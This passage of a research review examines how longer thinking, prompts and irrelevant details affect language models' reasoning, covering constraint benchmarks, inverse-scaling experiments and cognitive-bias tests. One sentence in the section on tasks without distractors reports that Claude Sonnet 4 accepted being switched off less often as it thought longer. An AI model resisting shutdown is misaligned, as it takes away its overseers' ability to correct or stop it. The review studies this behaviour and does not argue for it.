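Li and colleagues retested the same four approaches in July 2026 with better materials. Their set of 100 scenarios, CORE-100, uses the same four versions, but its Active and Removed texts differ in length by an average of a quarter of a word, compared with 10.2 words in HOB. Only four of the 100 HOB pairs they audited met their standard for a minimal edit. Human raters had to agree on the right answer to each version. The models chose between two labelled options, and a simple program read the choice, so no grader had to interpret the reply.

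The prompts did no better this time. Li and colleagues planned 12 comparisons in advance, testing three prompts on each of four models. Only one showed a reliable gain in selectivity, an increase of 0.04 when DeepSeek-R1 was asked to break down the goal. The prompt about an unavailable resource, which they kept out of the 12, made DeepSeek-R1 apply the condition wrongly 31 points more often.

However, most of the harm from the other prompts disappeared. The next table compares accuracy on the Removed versions in the two experiments. The figures for the step-by-step prompt are the baselines plus the reported changes.

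| Model | May, no prompt | May, step by step | May, thinking budgets | July, no prompt | July, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.02 to 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.17 to 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 to 0.22 | 0.83 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.17 to 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

In May, asking DeepSeek-R1 to think step by step cut its accuracy from 0.76 to 0.20. Giving it a budget it could not use had about the same effect. In July, asking it to think step by step lowered its accuracy by one point. The models had the same identifiers in both months (the July paper calls the Gemini model 3.1 Pro), so the difference probably comes from the scenarios, the answer format or the grading.

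### A possible fault in the grading

The grading is the most likely cause. In the May experiment, one model, Qwen3-32B, judged all 208,000 answers. Li and colleagues later showed that the wrong instructions can make a model grade Removed versions badly. They had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers from CORE-100 for which they already knew the model's choice. When the instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the reply, GPT-5.4 agreed with the known choice every time. When the instructions also described the condition from the Active version, it graded all 360 answers to the other three versions correctly but marked 95 of the 96 correct Removed answers as wrong.

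A grader with that second set of instructions would produce the collapse whatever the models answered. This would also explain why DeepSeek-R1 seemed to change when its thinking had not. The explanation requires that the May runs with prompts and budgets used different grading instructions from the baseline runs, where accuracy on the Removed versions looked normal. HOB's own instructions specified when a scenario no longer had the condition, and the later runs could have omitted this.

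This remains a conjecture, since Li and colleagues did not regrade the sweep. It also fits Claude better than the other three models. A grader that rejects 95 of every 96 correct answers would leave accuracy near 1%, which matches Claude's accuracy, but the others scored 17% to 22%. Regrading the stored answers to the Removed versions with neutral instructions would test the idea without rerunning the models.

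The July results show that a thinking model need not over-correct heavily. DeepSeek-R1 chose the cautious option in only 12% of Removed trials, close to the human raters' 10%. The ten models ranged from 12% to 39%, so milder over-correction is common. But these runs used each provider's default thinking settings, and Li and colleagues state that they did not test different budgets on paired scenarios. Their results cast doubt on the harm reported in May but do not show that thinking helps.

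Models also still miss the condition. On the 16 CORE-100 scenarios where an object has to be at the destination, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini were right every time, DeepSeek-R1 85% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 47%. When the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models correctly recommended driving 46% of the time on average.

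A model's index can change sign when the scenarios improve. GPT-OSS-120B had an index of −0.19 in May, which put it among the models that miss conditions. Its July accuracies of 0.87 and 0.76 give +0.11, which would put it among those that over-apply them. This change matters because Li, Krishnan and Padman had proposed different remedies for the two groups.

### Encoded but not used

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* takes its title from a separate experiment on the internals of two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. At each layer, a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for every token. Li, Krishnan and Padman recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from this hidden state whether the prompt was an Active or a Removed version. At the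 best layer, the probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, where guessing would give 50%.

So the hidden state contains information that distinguishes the two versions, and in that sense the model has encoded the condition. Whether the model uses the information is a different question. The probe's reading correlated only weakly with the model's preference for the correct answer, at 0.13 for Qwen3-14B and 0.22 for GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers had set 0.30 in advance as the threshold for a real link. (They report that no layer reached it, but one layer of GPT-OSS-20B did, at 0.302.)

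Activation patching tests more directly whether a model uses the condition. The researchers ran the Explicit version, copied the last token's hidden state at a given layer, and pasted it over the corresponding state while the model processed the Active version. If that layer passes the condition on to the decision, the patch should shift the model towards the correct answer. In Qwen3-14B, the log-odds of the correct answer over the shortcut rose from 1.40 to 7.78, or from odds of about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B they fell by 0.07, effectively no change.

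Pasting the state into a Removed version, where "drive" is the wrong answer, lowered Qwen3-14B's log-odds only from 1.66 to 0.82, so the model still leaned towards walking. If the state had carried the answer "drive" rather than the condition, it should have pushed the model strongly towards driving.

"Encoded but not used" therefore describes GPT-OSS-20B best, but even there the evidence has limits. The researchers patched one layer at a time, and the model might combine information from several. The probe may also have detected style rather than the condition if the Removed texts were longer or worded differently, as in HOB. The distance curves also suggest that the condition influenced GPT-OSS-20B's choice, but too little to overcome the short distance, since its score for the car wash was on average 2.0 lower than for the coffee shop.

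Results from two models can show that such a gap between information and decision exists, but not how common it is. Neither model was in the budget sweep, and neither showed the tendency to over-apply conditions that was reported there. The measurements also stop at the end of the prompt, so they don't show how the models would have used the information in a reasoning trace.

### Thinking on and off, and newer models

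*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of thinking with no thinking. It contains 100 short puzzles in 20 categories, one of which has the same structure as the car wash question. A typical puzzle in that category is whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when the boat needs repairing. Tang ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking on and off. In this category, thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 13.3 points and lowered Claude's by 6.7.

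Those differences are two answers and one answer out of 15. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the totals are out of 300 answers per model, which works out to three runs per question and 15 answers per category. Claude got 11 of 15 right without thinking and 10 with it. Across all 300 answers, GPT-5.4 got ten more right with thinking and Claude got nine more.

Tang also argues that models sometimes overthink, because thinking lowered accuracy in some categories. The largest drop, 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 on questions about everyday physics, is a difference of four answers. On questions that depend on the exact scope of a word, thinking lowered Claude's accuracy by 20 points and raised GPT-5.4's by 13.3. With five questions in a category, a changed answer to one question can move the score by 20 points. The set also has no Removed versions, so even a solid gain could come from a stronger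 preference for the cautious answer.

The effect of prompts on the car-wash question is just as hard to interpret. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tried to find which part of an interview-coaching system's prompt made it recommend driving when every standalone model recommended walking. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested STAR, a reasoning template from that prompt, on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the template alone, the model recommended driving in 100 of 100 trials. When the template was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind used in real products, the model did so in 0 and 6 of 20.

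Only two of those six correct replies mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash, while five other replies mentioned it but did not clearly recommend driving. All the trials used the same question, for which driving is the right answer, so they cannot show whether the template made the model more sensitive to the condition or just more likely to recommend driving.

Newer models still make this kind of mistake. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 spotted the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases, compared with 44.5% for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, compared with 41.2% for GPT-5.4. DeepSeek-R1, which always thinks, did so in 23.8%. These rates understate how well the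 models would do on ordinary requests, because the researchers kept the wordings that a strong reasoning model had failed on.

Models often noticed the problem and went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, did this in 44.0% of cases and refused in 27.1%. Wu and colleagues report that it complied 86.2% of the time after recognising the trap, but that figure excludes cases in which it recognised the trap and refused. They also asked four models directly about the underlying fact in cases where the models had noticed the problem and complied. The models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This agrees with the idea that models know more than they use, though the result is less surprising because the models had already noticed the problem once.

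Wu and colleagues also found that a short instruction to check whether a task is feasible helped two models avoid many more of the traps. But every request in their set was impossible, so a model that objected to everything would also have improved. They did not vary thinking, so the progress from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 and from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 could come from any difference between the models.

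## Does longer thinking make irrelevant details count for more?

Longer thinking can make a model more likely to use an irrelevant detail, but the clearest evidence comes from three 2025 Claude models answering questions designed to produce the effect. Gema and colleagues asked models to count two objects and added irrelevant numbers or computer code to the question. The Claude models got almost every question right with thinking off and made more mistakes as they thought longer. OpenAI's models behaved differently, and adding sentences about unrelated subjects did almost no harm. The paper, released in July 2025 and later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, calls a drop in accuracy with more thinking *inverse scaling*.

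### The tasks and the instructions

The nine models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and the open-weight models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The main counting sets contain 5,000 questions whose answer is always 2. Half include one to five sentences of irrelevant numbers, and the other half one to five snippets of Python code. Another 812 questions imitate famous paradoxes. The models also predicted students' grades from their habits, solved 200 logic puzzles and answered 15 questionnaires about AI safety.

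In the main design, the instructions gave a token budget and added, "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS". That order might itself make a model look for complications. But the Claude models also got worse on the questions with irrelevant numbers in two designs without it. In one, the instructions gave a budget but said the model need not use it all. In the other, the instructions did not mention a budget, and Gema and colleagues ranked the answers by length. They counted a decline only if accuracy fell by more than two points and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

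### How two games became 26

In one prompt, Claude Opus 4 has to calculate how many games you have, given that you have a board game and a video game. The prompt also includes a 13% probability that the games came from abroad, a 61% probability about who gave them to you, and a friend's opinion that you are unlikely to have more than 38 games and that the number is probably divisible by 2.

With thinking off, Opus 4 wrote several lines of working in its visible reply before answering 2. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same behavior in newer Claude models.

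With a budget of 16,384 tokens, Opus 4 reached 2 early in its trace and noted that it was probably overcomplicating the problem. It then went back to the percentages because such precise figures might be a hint. Multiplying 13 by 2 gave 26, which is even and below 38. The model went back to 2, then to the percentages again, and settled on 26. In its visible reply, it argued that the word "calculate" called for a calculation with the given numbers. Opus 4 avoided this "use every number" shortcut until it had time to look for a use for the 13.

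Across all the questions with irrelevant numbers, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its traces grew longer. With irrelevant code, it fell to about 80%. Gema and colleagues found that, as in the games example, the model often considered the simple answer before going back to the distractors.

A person might hesitate over this prompt too. People don't normally remark that someone who owns two games is unlikely to own more than 38, so the sentence suggests that the count is uncertain. Gema and colleagues accept that trying to use all the information given may be desirable in general. They also say they designed their tasks to find conditions that trigger a decline, because existing benchmarks did not show one. The counting results therefore show that longer thinking can do this kind of harm, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

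The two main counting sets also have no version without distractors, so the cue effect at each budget can't be measured. A side experiment partly fills this gap by keeping the counting questions but replacing the numbers and code with sentences about AI alignment, cognitive biases or philosophy. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect at every length, dropping by at most about two points, even though one of the sentences mentioned a total of 4, a wrong answer the models could have copied. So long thinking alone does not make models miscount. The harm seems to depend on distractors that look useful for solving the problem.

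*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this with different tasks. Distractors reduced accuracy most when they overlapped with the information a model needed. Models handled extra irrelevant items fairly well in mathematics, but their accuracy fell faster on analogy puzzles, where each extra item added another possible rule.

### Predicting grades from sleep instead of study

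In the grades task, Gema and colleagues asked models to use the daily habits of 500 students from a public dataset to predict each student's grade on a scale of 0 to 10. Study hours were by far the best predictor; their correlation with grades was 0.73. With thinking off, Opus 4's predictions mostly followed study hours. As its thinking budget grew, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep, stress and physical activity.

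One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and did 9.0 hours of physical activity. His grade was 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 with thinking off, 6.7 with a 1,024-token budget and 5 with a 16,384-token budget. Both traces included the argument that so much exercise on so little sleep would exhaust him, which counted for more in the longer one.

The 9.0 hours may not describe exercise. The student's hours add up to exactly 24, a total that appears in the trace, and so do the hours in the other three records that the paper prints. This suggests that "physical activity" is whatever time the other entries leave. A longer trace could have used the total to dismiss the figure, but Opus 4 used it as evidence that the record made sense.

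This mistake is more understandable than the 26 games. Tired students probably do get worse grades in general, and a single record doesn't show that sleep hardly matters in this dataset. Longer thinking introduced a sensible belief that was wrong here. Gema and colleagues call this a shift from reasonable priors to spurious features, but the same shift might have improved predictions on another dataset.

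The decline was also inconsistent across models. The main text reports steady declines for Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and o3-mini, and an improvement for Qwen3-32B. It describes Sonnet 4's results as noisy or flat, but an appendix says that all the Claude models got worse. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes answered with the student's ID number instead of a grade. One such answer can outweigh hundreds of ordinary errors, so DeepSeek-R1's averages are weak evidence for or against a decline.

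Worked examples mostly solved the problem. When the prompt included eight or 16 other students with their grades, all nine models made smaller errors, and longer thinking no longer affected the errors of any model except o3-mini, which still got worse. The models looked for the most similar student. For a student who studied 9.5 hours a day, Opus 4 found an example student with nearly the same habits and a grade of 8.98, and predicted 8.9, close to the correct answer of 8.98.

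That strategy depends on having the right examples. In a variant, Gema and colleagues split the students into groups so that more study went with lower grades within each group but higher grades overall. Typical errors were 0.2 to 0.25 when the examples came from the student's own group and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from another. More thinking did not reduce the errors in either case. The researchers did not add worked examples to the counting questions, so it is unclear whether they would have helped there.

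### Claude and OpenAI models failed differently

The table shows what happened to accuracy as the thinking budget grew, in the design that told models to use all their tokens.

| Task | Claude models | OpenAI o-series | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting with irrelevant numbers | All three got worse | o3 and o3-mini stayed nearly perfect; o4-mini improved | Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B improved, then levelled off; DeepSeek-R1 was noisy |
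| Counting with irrelevant code | All three got worse | All three improved but stayed below Opus 4 | Qwen3-32B got worse; the others were flat |
| Counting framed as a famous paradox | All three got worse | Improved, from low accuracy | Qwen3-32B improved; the others got worse |
| Grades, no examples | Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 got worse; accounts of Sonnet 4 conflict | o3-mini got worse; the others changed little | Qwen3-32B improved; DeepSeek-R1 got worse; QwQ-32B was noisy |
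| Logic puzzles | Improved, unevenly for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | o3-mini improved; the others were noisy | Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B were noisy; accounts of DeepSeek-R1 conflict |

OpenAI's models were clearly more robust to irrelevant numbers. This may be partly because o3 wrote shorter traces on those questions, which gave it fewer chances to make a mistake. On the code questions, OpenAI's models improved with more thinking but still scored lower than Opus 4 did after its decline.

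Such differences between models seem to be common. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that, among questions a model answered correctly with a smaller thinking budget but incorrectly with a larger one, 86% to 94% showed this pattern for only one model.

The o-series had more trouble with questions framed like well-known problems. The birthday paradox is the surprising fact that in a group of 23 people, there is about a 50% chance that two share a birthday. Gema and colleagues wrote a question that mentions a room of *n* people and a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 often began by saying that the problem resembled the paradox, then applied the paradox's complicated solution.

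The evidence for o3 is indirect because OpenAI does not show the model's reasoning traces. Its accuracy rose when the researchers added irrelevant sentences to the paradox questions. They think the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise, so o3 answered the question it had actually received. This is plausible, and it would mean that irrelevant details can sometimes help by hiding a stronger cue. But it does not show that longer thinking makes the framing more misleading for o3. In an appendix, the researchers report that the o-series improved with longer reasoning on these questions, so the weakness was already there when the models thought briefly.

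Familiar framings still affect newer models. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine recent models ordinary questions that were written like riddles but contained no trick. The models used riddle-style reasoning on 49.7% of these questions, compared with 82.7% of genuine riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually distinguished the two, but each of the other eight treated more than a third of the ordinary questions as riddles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) similarly found that eleven models rarely adjusted their reasoning when a small change to a well-known puzzle changed its answer. Neither finding establishes that a longer trace strengthens the effect of framing.

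### Tasks on which longer thinking did no harm

Gema and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on four standard sets of school arithmetic problems, and accuracy hardly changed with reasoning length. One set, GSM-IC, adds an irrelevant sentence to each problem. The researchers kept only the hardest versions, in which the extra sentence was on the same topic and contained a number close to the right answer.

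This is evidence against a general rule that longer thinking amplifies irrelevant details, but the models wrote fewer than 1,000 thinking tokens on these problems, less than on the counting questions with irrelevant numbers. The test may therefore not have reached the lengths at which accuracy falls. The extra facts in GSM-IC are also easy to read and ignore, while the probability statements in the counting questions look harder than the question itself and can lead the model to work on them.

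The models mostly improved or stayed the same on nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Sonnet 4 was the exception on one task, which asks for an unusual ending to a well-known phrase. Its accuracy dropped when thinking was on but did not fall further as the budget grew.

On the logic puzzles, several models improved with more thinking when the instructions set the budget, but all nine did worse on longer answers when the researchers ranked answers by length instead. Gema and colleagues suggest that models overthink more when they choose their own length. Bad starts would produce the same pattern, as with other ranked samples. However, *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found nearly equal accuracy in natural and forced traces of 12,000 to 16,000 tokens on mathematics problems (47.3% and 48.2%).

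The puzzle results weakly suggest that distractors matter. In the design with set budgets, o3 clearly improved with longer thinking only on the largest puzzles, the only ones without irrelevant clues. But these are also the hardest, so longer thinking had more room to help.

The safety questionnaires contain no distractors, and most results were flat or noisy. The clearest exception was Sonnet 4, whose share of answers accepting being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as it thought longer. For o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%.

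### Results on newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of these tasks on the frontier models of 2026. All nine models in the original paper are now at least a year old, and their developers have replaced most of them several times. Some newer studies examine related questions.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study. It added irrelevant documents, old conversations or misleading passages to 11 existing tests. Misleading passages written to resemble the question cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 84% to 33% on one test of multi-document questions, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 76.0% to 41.4% on the same mathematics problems. These effects are large, but the models are from 2025.

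Lee and colleagues also claim that accuracy falls as thinking grows when distractors are present. They sorted questions by how closely the distractor resembled the question, and found that with closer distractors, the models thought for longer and got fewer answers right. But they varied the distractor rather than the length of thinking, so the closer distractors may have caused both changes.

Some evidence suggests that irrelevant details count for less with longer thinking. In *DAGGER* (2026), adding irrelevant quantities to mathematics word problems cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model without a thinking mode, from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set. Reasoning models lost only 14.2 to 19.9 points, while using about five times as many tokens. But they were also trained differently from the ordinary models, so thinking length may not explain the smaller loss.

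Two studies of newer models vary the effort level itself, although neither tests distractors. *CaveBench* (2026) asks models for a series of six judgements about pictures of physical apparatus. Going from low to high effort raised the accuracy of one of OpenAI's Sol models from 59.5% to 74.0%, but lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5% to 8.0%. The paper suggests that more effort can draw a model's attention to more details of an image without ensuring that it interprets them correctly. This resembles the explanation for the counting errors, but Gemini's decline is only about 15 of 200 questions, and the paper's explanation is untested.

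*SciResearch-Eval* (2026) measured scientific judgement in automated experiments, with preregistered hypotheses about effort. Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models improved steeply as they reasoned more, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. The effect of extra thinking can evidently differ between generations of a developer's models, so the counting results from Opus 4 may not apply to Opus 5.5.

### Why a longer trace might use more of the prompt

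Gema and colleagues suggest that longer thinking lets a model search the prompt exhaustively. In a short trace, the model stops once it finds the two games, but in a longer one it goes back over the prompt, finds the unused 13% and 61%, and tries to fit them in.

A simple model makes the idea easier to test. Suppose that on each pass through the prompt, a model that has the right answer has a chance $q$ of replacing it with one that uses an irrelevant detail. A model that has a wrong answer has a chance $r$ of returning to the right one. After many passes, the share of right answers settles at

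$$\frac{r}{q+r}.$$

If $q$ is 1% and $r$ is 6% (both invented), accuracy starts near 100% and settles at about 86%, close to Opus 4's result with irrelevant numbers. A small tendency to use irrelevant details can therefore noticeably lower accuracy over a long trace. Other explanations of the decline differ mainly over what $q$ depends on.

If the cause is that the model looks for a way to use each distractor, $q$ should be high for distractors that look usable and close to zero for the rest. The result with philosophical and other unrelated sentences fits this prediction. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reviews a rival explanation, that every reasoning step carries some risk of error, so longer traces accumulate more errors. The paper's own explanation is the limited capacity of the model's attention. If step errors were the cause, accuracy should also fall on long traces with unrelated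 distractors, but it hardly did.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, describe long reasoning differently. They split errors into bias, which is the same mistake every time, and variance, which changes from run to run. As models reasoned for longer, more of their error came from variance. If that holds for the counting questions, the wrong answers to one prompt should be scattered. If the models are instead finding uses for the prompt's numbers, the wrong answers should be ones those numbers can produce, such as 26. Tallying the wrong answers from many runs of the same prompt would help to distinguish the two accounts, but a prompt with five distractors can produce many different wrong answers, so some scatter would fit both.

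Longer thinking may also make a model more confident in its first guess. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes this in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. The model declined to answer a factual question at low effort, but at higher effort it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. This doesn't explain the games example well, because there the model's first answer was correct and the model abandoned it.

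*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that models trained to reason about images generally mentioned irrelevant objects in their reasoning more often than the models they were built from, and that these mentions were concentrated in wrong answers. Lee and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B on the counting questions with irrelevant numbers and found that it paid more attention to the distractors when it answered wrongly. Neither result shows that the distractors caused the errors, since a model may reread them because it is already struggling with the question.

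Changing the model is a stronger test. *SWEET* (2026) made models more robust to irrelevant features by editing their weights to suppress reliance on them. It also distinguishes two faults in five models' reasoning: mixing irrelevant details with relevant ones, and repeatedly questioning sound steps. The games trace contains both. Lee and colleagues instead trained three models with an extra reward for picking out the useful passage in the prompt. Compared with rewarding only correct answers, this raised average scores in all nine combinations of model and distractor type, but by less than five points in eight of them. So using irrelevant details seems to cause some of the errors, but neither experiment varied how long the models thought.

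Researchers could test the role of length more directly by letting an open-weight model think for 1,000 tokens with the distractors visible, then blocking its attention to them and letting it continue. Accuracy should then stop falling if the errors come from rereading the distractors, except where the trace has already copied them, but it should keep falling if long traces simply accumulate errors. Qwen3-32B would suit this test because it got worse with longer thinking on the questions with irrelevant code.

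## Does thinking weaken the pull of anchors and frames?

Thinking probably doesn't weaken the pull of anchors, and its effect on frames seems to depend on the question. A *frame* is the way a question words its facts, such as giving a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. Kraishan ran the best-controlled experiment on both and found no sign that thinking weakened either. Other researchers have found reasoning models that resist frames, but mostly on questions that arithmetic can settle.

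### Thirty decisions in two versions

The questions come from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 30,000 tests in which a manager must make a decision. Kraishan picked six biases, randomly drew five tests for each, and fixed this set of 30 before calling any model.

One anchoring test in the benchmark concerns a marketing manager at a telecommunications company deciding what share of a budget to spend promoting a new service package on social media. The 11 options run from 0% to 100%. The control version contains only the allocation question, while the treatment version adds a question before it, "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" Suppose a model's ten control answers average option 5 (40%) and its ten treatment answers average option 6.6 (56%). With the direction setting $k$ at 1, the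 signed score is the shift divided by the ten steps of the scale, or (6.6 − 5)/10 = 0.16.

The answers here are invented, but 0.16 is about the average anchoring score Kraishan found. An irrelevant question about 87% therefore moved allocations by roughly 16 percentage points.

The panel had seven models from four families, so that each reasoning model had a counterpart that did not think. The counterpart was a sibling model for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3's thinking variant, and the same model with thinking turned off for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Each model answered each version ten times per setting, for 12,350 calls in all. Kraishan discarded 1,300 of them because DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had kept reasoning when the thinking ceiling was zero. The program that read the answers accepted only numbers in the range of the options, which reduced the risk of recording a repeated anchor as an answer.

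### Bias did not shrink with thinking

In all four families, the thinking model was slightly more biased than its non-thinking counterpart. Its average absolute bias score was higher by 0.056 for GPT-5.1, about 0.03 for Claude, 0.026 for DeepSeek and 0.015 for Qwen. The pooled difference of 0.031 was not statistically significant (p = .157).

The 95% interval for that difference was −0.010 to +0.074. The average score without thinking was roughly 0.25, so the data are hard to reconcile with a reduction of more than about 4%. This is stronger evidence than simply failing to find a difference, but it applies only to these 30 questions and the amounts of thinking the models did.

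Kraishan then related the size of the bias to the thinking tokens each model actually used, since the requested ceilings had so little effect on three of the four thinking models. No model's bias fell reliably as its thinking grew. Claude's stayed flat between zero and about 800 tokens. GPT-5.1's rose by 0.008 for each doubling, but that model either did not think or used about 117 tokens, which is nearly seven doublings from nothing. The slope therefore reflects the same difference of about 0.056 between thinking and not thinking.

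The results for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 are less informative. One analysis of Qwen3 estimated that bias fell by 0.066 with each doubling. That would be a large correction, but the estimate was too noisy to distinguish from zero (p = .213). A second analysis of the same data gave a small estimate in the opposite direction. Bad starts could also distort the results for both models.

The six biases differed a lot. The table gives each bias's average signed score over all models and budgets. Kraishan intends a positive score to mean a shift in the direction the bias predicts for people.

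| Bias | What differs between the two versions | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | One version first mentions a percentage | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Framing | The same figure appears in positive or negative wording | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | A sure gain and a gamble swap places | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |
| Confirmation | The model has or has not already made its decision | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
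| Escalation of commitment | The model or someone else made a failing decision | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Availability | One version mentions a recent example | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |

In all seven models, the effect was positive for anchoring and negative for framing, loss aversion, confirmation and escalation. Only anchoring and framing passed a test that counted the five questions, not the many calls, as independent evidence. None of the six biases changed reliably with the number of tokens actually used.

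### What a negative score means

A model with a negative framing score still reacts to the wording. Suppose one report says 80% of customers renewed and another says 20% did not. People tend to rate the company higher after the first report, while a model with a negative score tends to rate it higher after the second. Both reports contain the same information, so the rating should not change. An average score of −0.336 is a shift of two points on the benchmark's seven-point scale.

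An auditor who checks only for human-like bias would miss this model's problem, and one who records only the size of the score would notice it but not know which way to correct for it. Averaging signed scores can also hide shifts, because +0.3 on one question and −0.3 on another average to zero.

Frames can push a model in different directions on different questions. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on a classic choice between a certain outcome and a risky one, and on an edited version. Jev chose the certain outcome in all 1,000 responses to the edited version, so counting choices would show no framing effect. But the probability it assigned to the risky option averaged 10.67 points lower when the question described losses, the reverse of the shift in the original version.

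### Are the negative scores real?

The minus signs in Kraishan's table may come from a mismatch between two formulas. Kraishan subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer and applies the direction setting $k$ supplied with each benchmark test. Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer, and their $k$ suits that order. Using their $k$ with the reversed subtraction would give a human-like framing effect a negative score. Kraishan says that positive scores always mean the human direction, and the paper's code may correct for the difference, so this remains a suspicion.

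Other results give it some support. The 20 models that Malberg and colleagues tested averaged +0.41 for framing and +0.33 for loss aversion. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared gain and loss wordings in 6,644 groups of prompts on seven models. The advice changed in 32% of the groups, most often from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. All seven models also rated the risk higher, on average, under the loss wording, as people tend to do. Kraishan suggests that newer models, repeated sampling or the small set of questions might explain the disagreement with the benchmark's results, but does not discuss the order of subtraction.

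Anchoring could have stayed positive even if the signs of the others were inverted. An anchor as high as 87% usually raises the treatment answer, so treatment minus control is positive when $k$ is 1. Running the released code on made-up answers with an obvious human-like framing effect would show whether the signs are right.

Inverting the signs would not change the sizes of the scores, so it would not affect the finding that thinking did not reduce bias. But it would change how to read one smaller finding. The average signed scores of Claude and GPT-5.1 moved further below zero with more thinking, by 0.006 and 0.010 per doubling. Kraishan reads this as a drift away from human behaviour, but if the signs are inverted, thinking made both models slightly more like people.

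The benchmark's loss aversion score has a separate problem, which is that it measures a steady preference rather than sensitivity to an irrelevant feature. In the test, a model chooses between a sure gain of $a$ and a gamble that pays $\lambda a$ or loses $a$ with equal probability. The second version only swaps the positions of the two options. A model that prefers the sure gain in both versions gets a large score because its answer moves from one end of the scale to the other. Loss aversion has an average size of at least 0.586 and contributes about a third of the overall average for the six biases.

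Kraishan suggests that the models may be choosing whichever option pays more on average. The gamble pays $(\lambda - 1)a/2$ on average, which is more than the sure gain only if $\lambda$ is above 3. Malberg and colleagues only require $\lambda$ to be above 2. At $\lambda = 2.5$ and $a = 100$, the gamble pays 75 on average, less than the sure gain of 100. Different values of $\lambda$ might be one reason the five questions gave such different results.

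### Repeating the anchor before answering

Kraishan also tested an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The anchoring score fell on all five questions, by 0.004 to 0.036 (mean 0.015), even though repeating the anchor might have strengthened its effect.

The evidence is only suggestive (p = .057). With five questions, even a shift in the same direction on all five would not be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided sign test, because chance alone would produce that result about 6% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁵). One of the seven models, DeepSeek-V3, became more anchored on average, and one other did not improve.

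The effect is also small. A change of −0.015 is 1.5 percentage points on the benchmark's scale, compared with an average anchoring shift of about 16 points. Kraishan contrasts this with thinking, which did not reliably change anchoring, but the experiment might have missed a benefit from thinking as small as 1.5 points. The experiment also lacked a neutral instruction of similar length, so the improvement could come from having any extra step before the answer.

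### Reasoning models that resisted frames

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on 220 scenarios covering eight biases and collected more than 2.8 million responses. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and one trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, resisted framing better than an ordinary model of the same size. The paper's score is one minus the share of biased answers. The next table compares reasoning models with ordinary models of the same size and family, in pairs I chose from the paper's results. The 70B comparison uses Llama 3.3.

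| Reasoning model | Framing, reasoning / ordinary | Anchoring, reasoning / ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.818 / 0.602 | 0.776 / 0.723 |
| R1-trained Qwen 32B | 0.865 / 0.602 | 0.728 / 0.723 |
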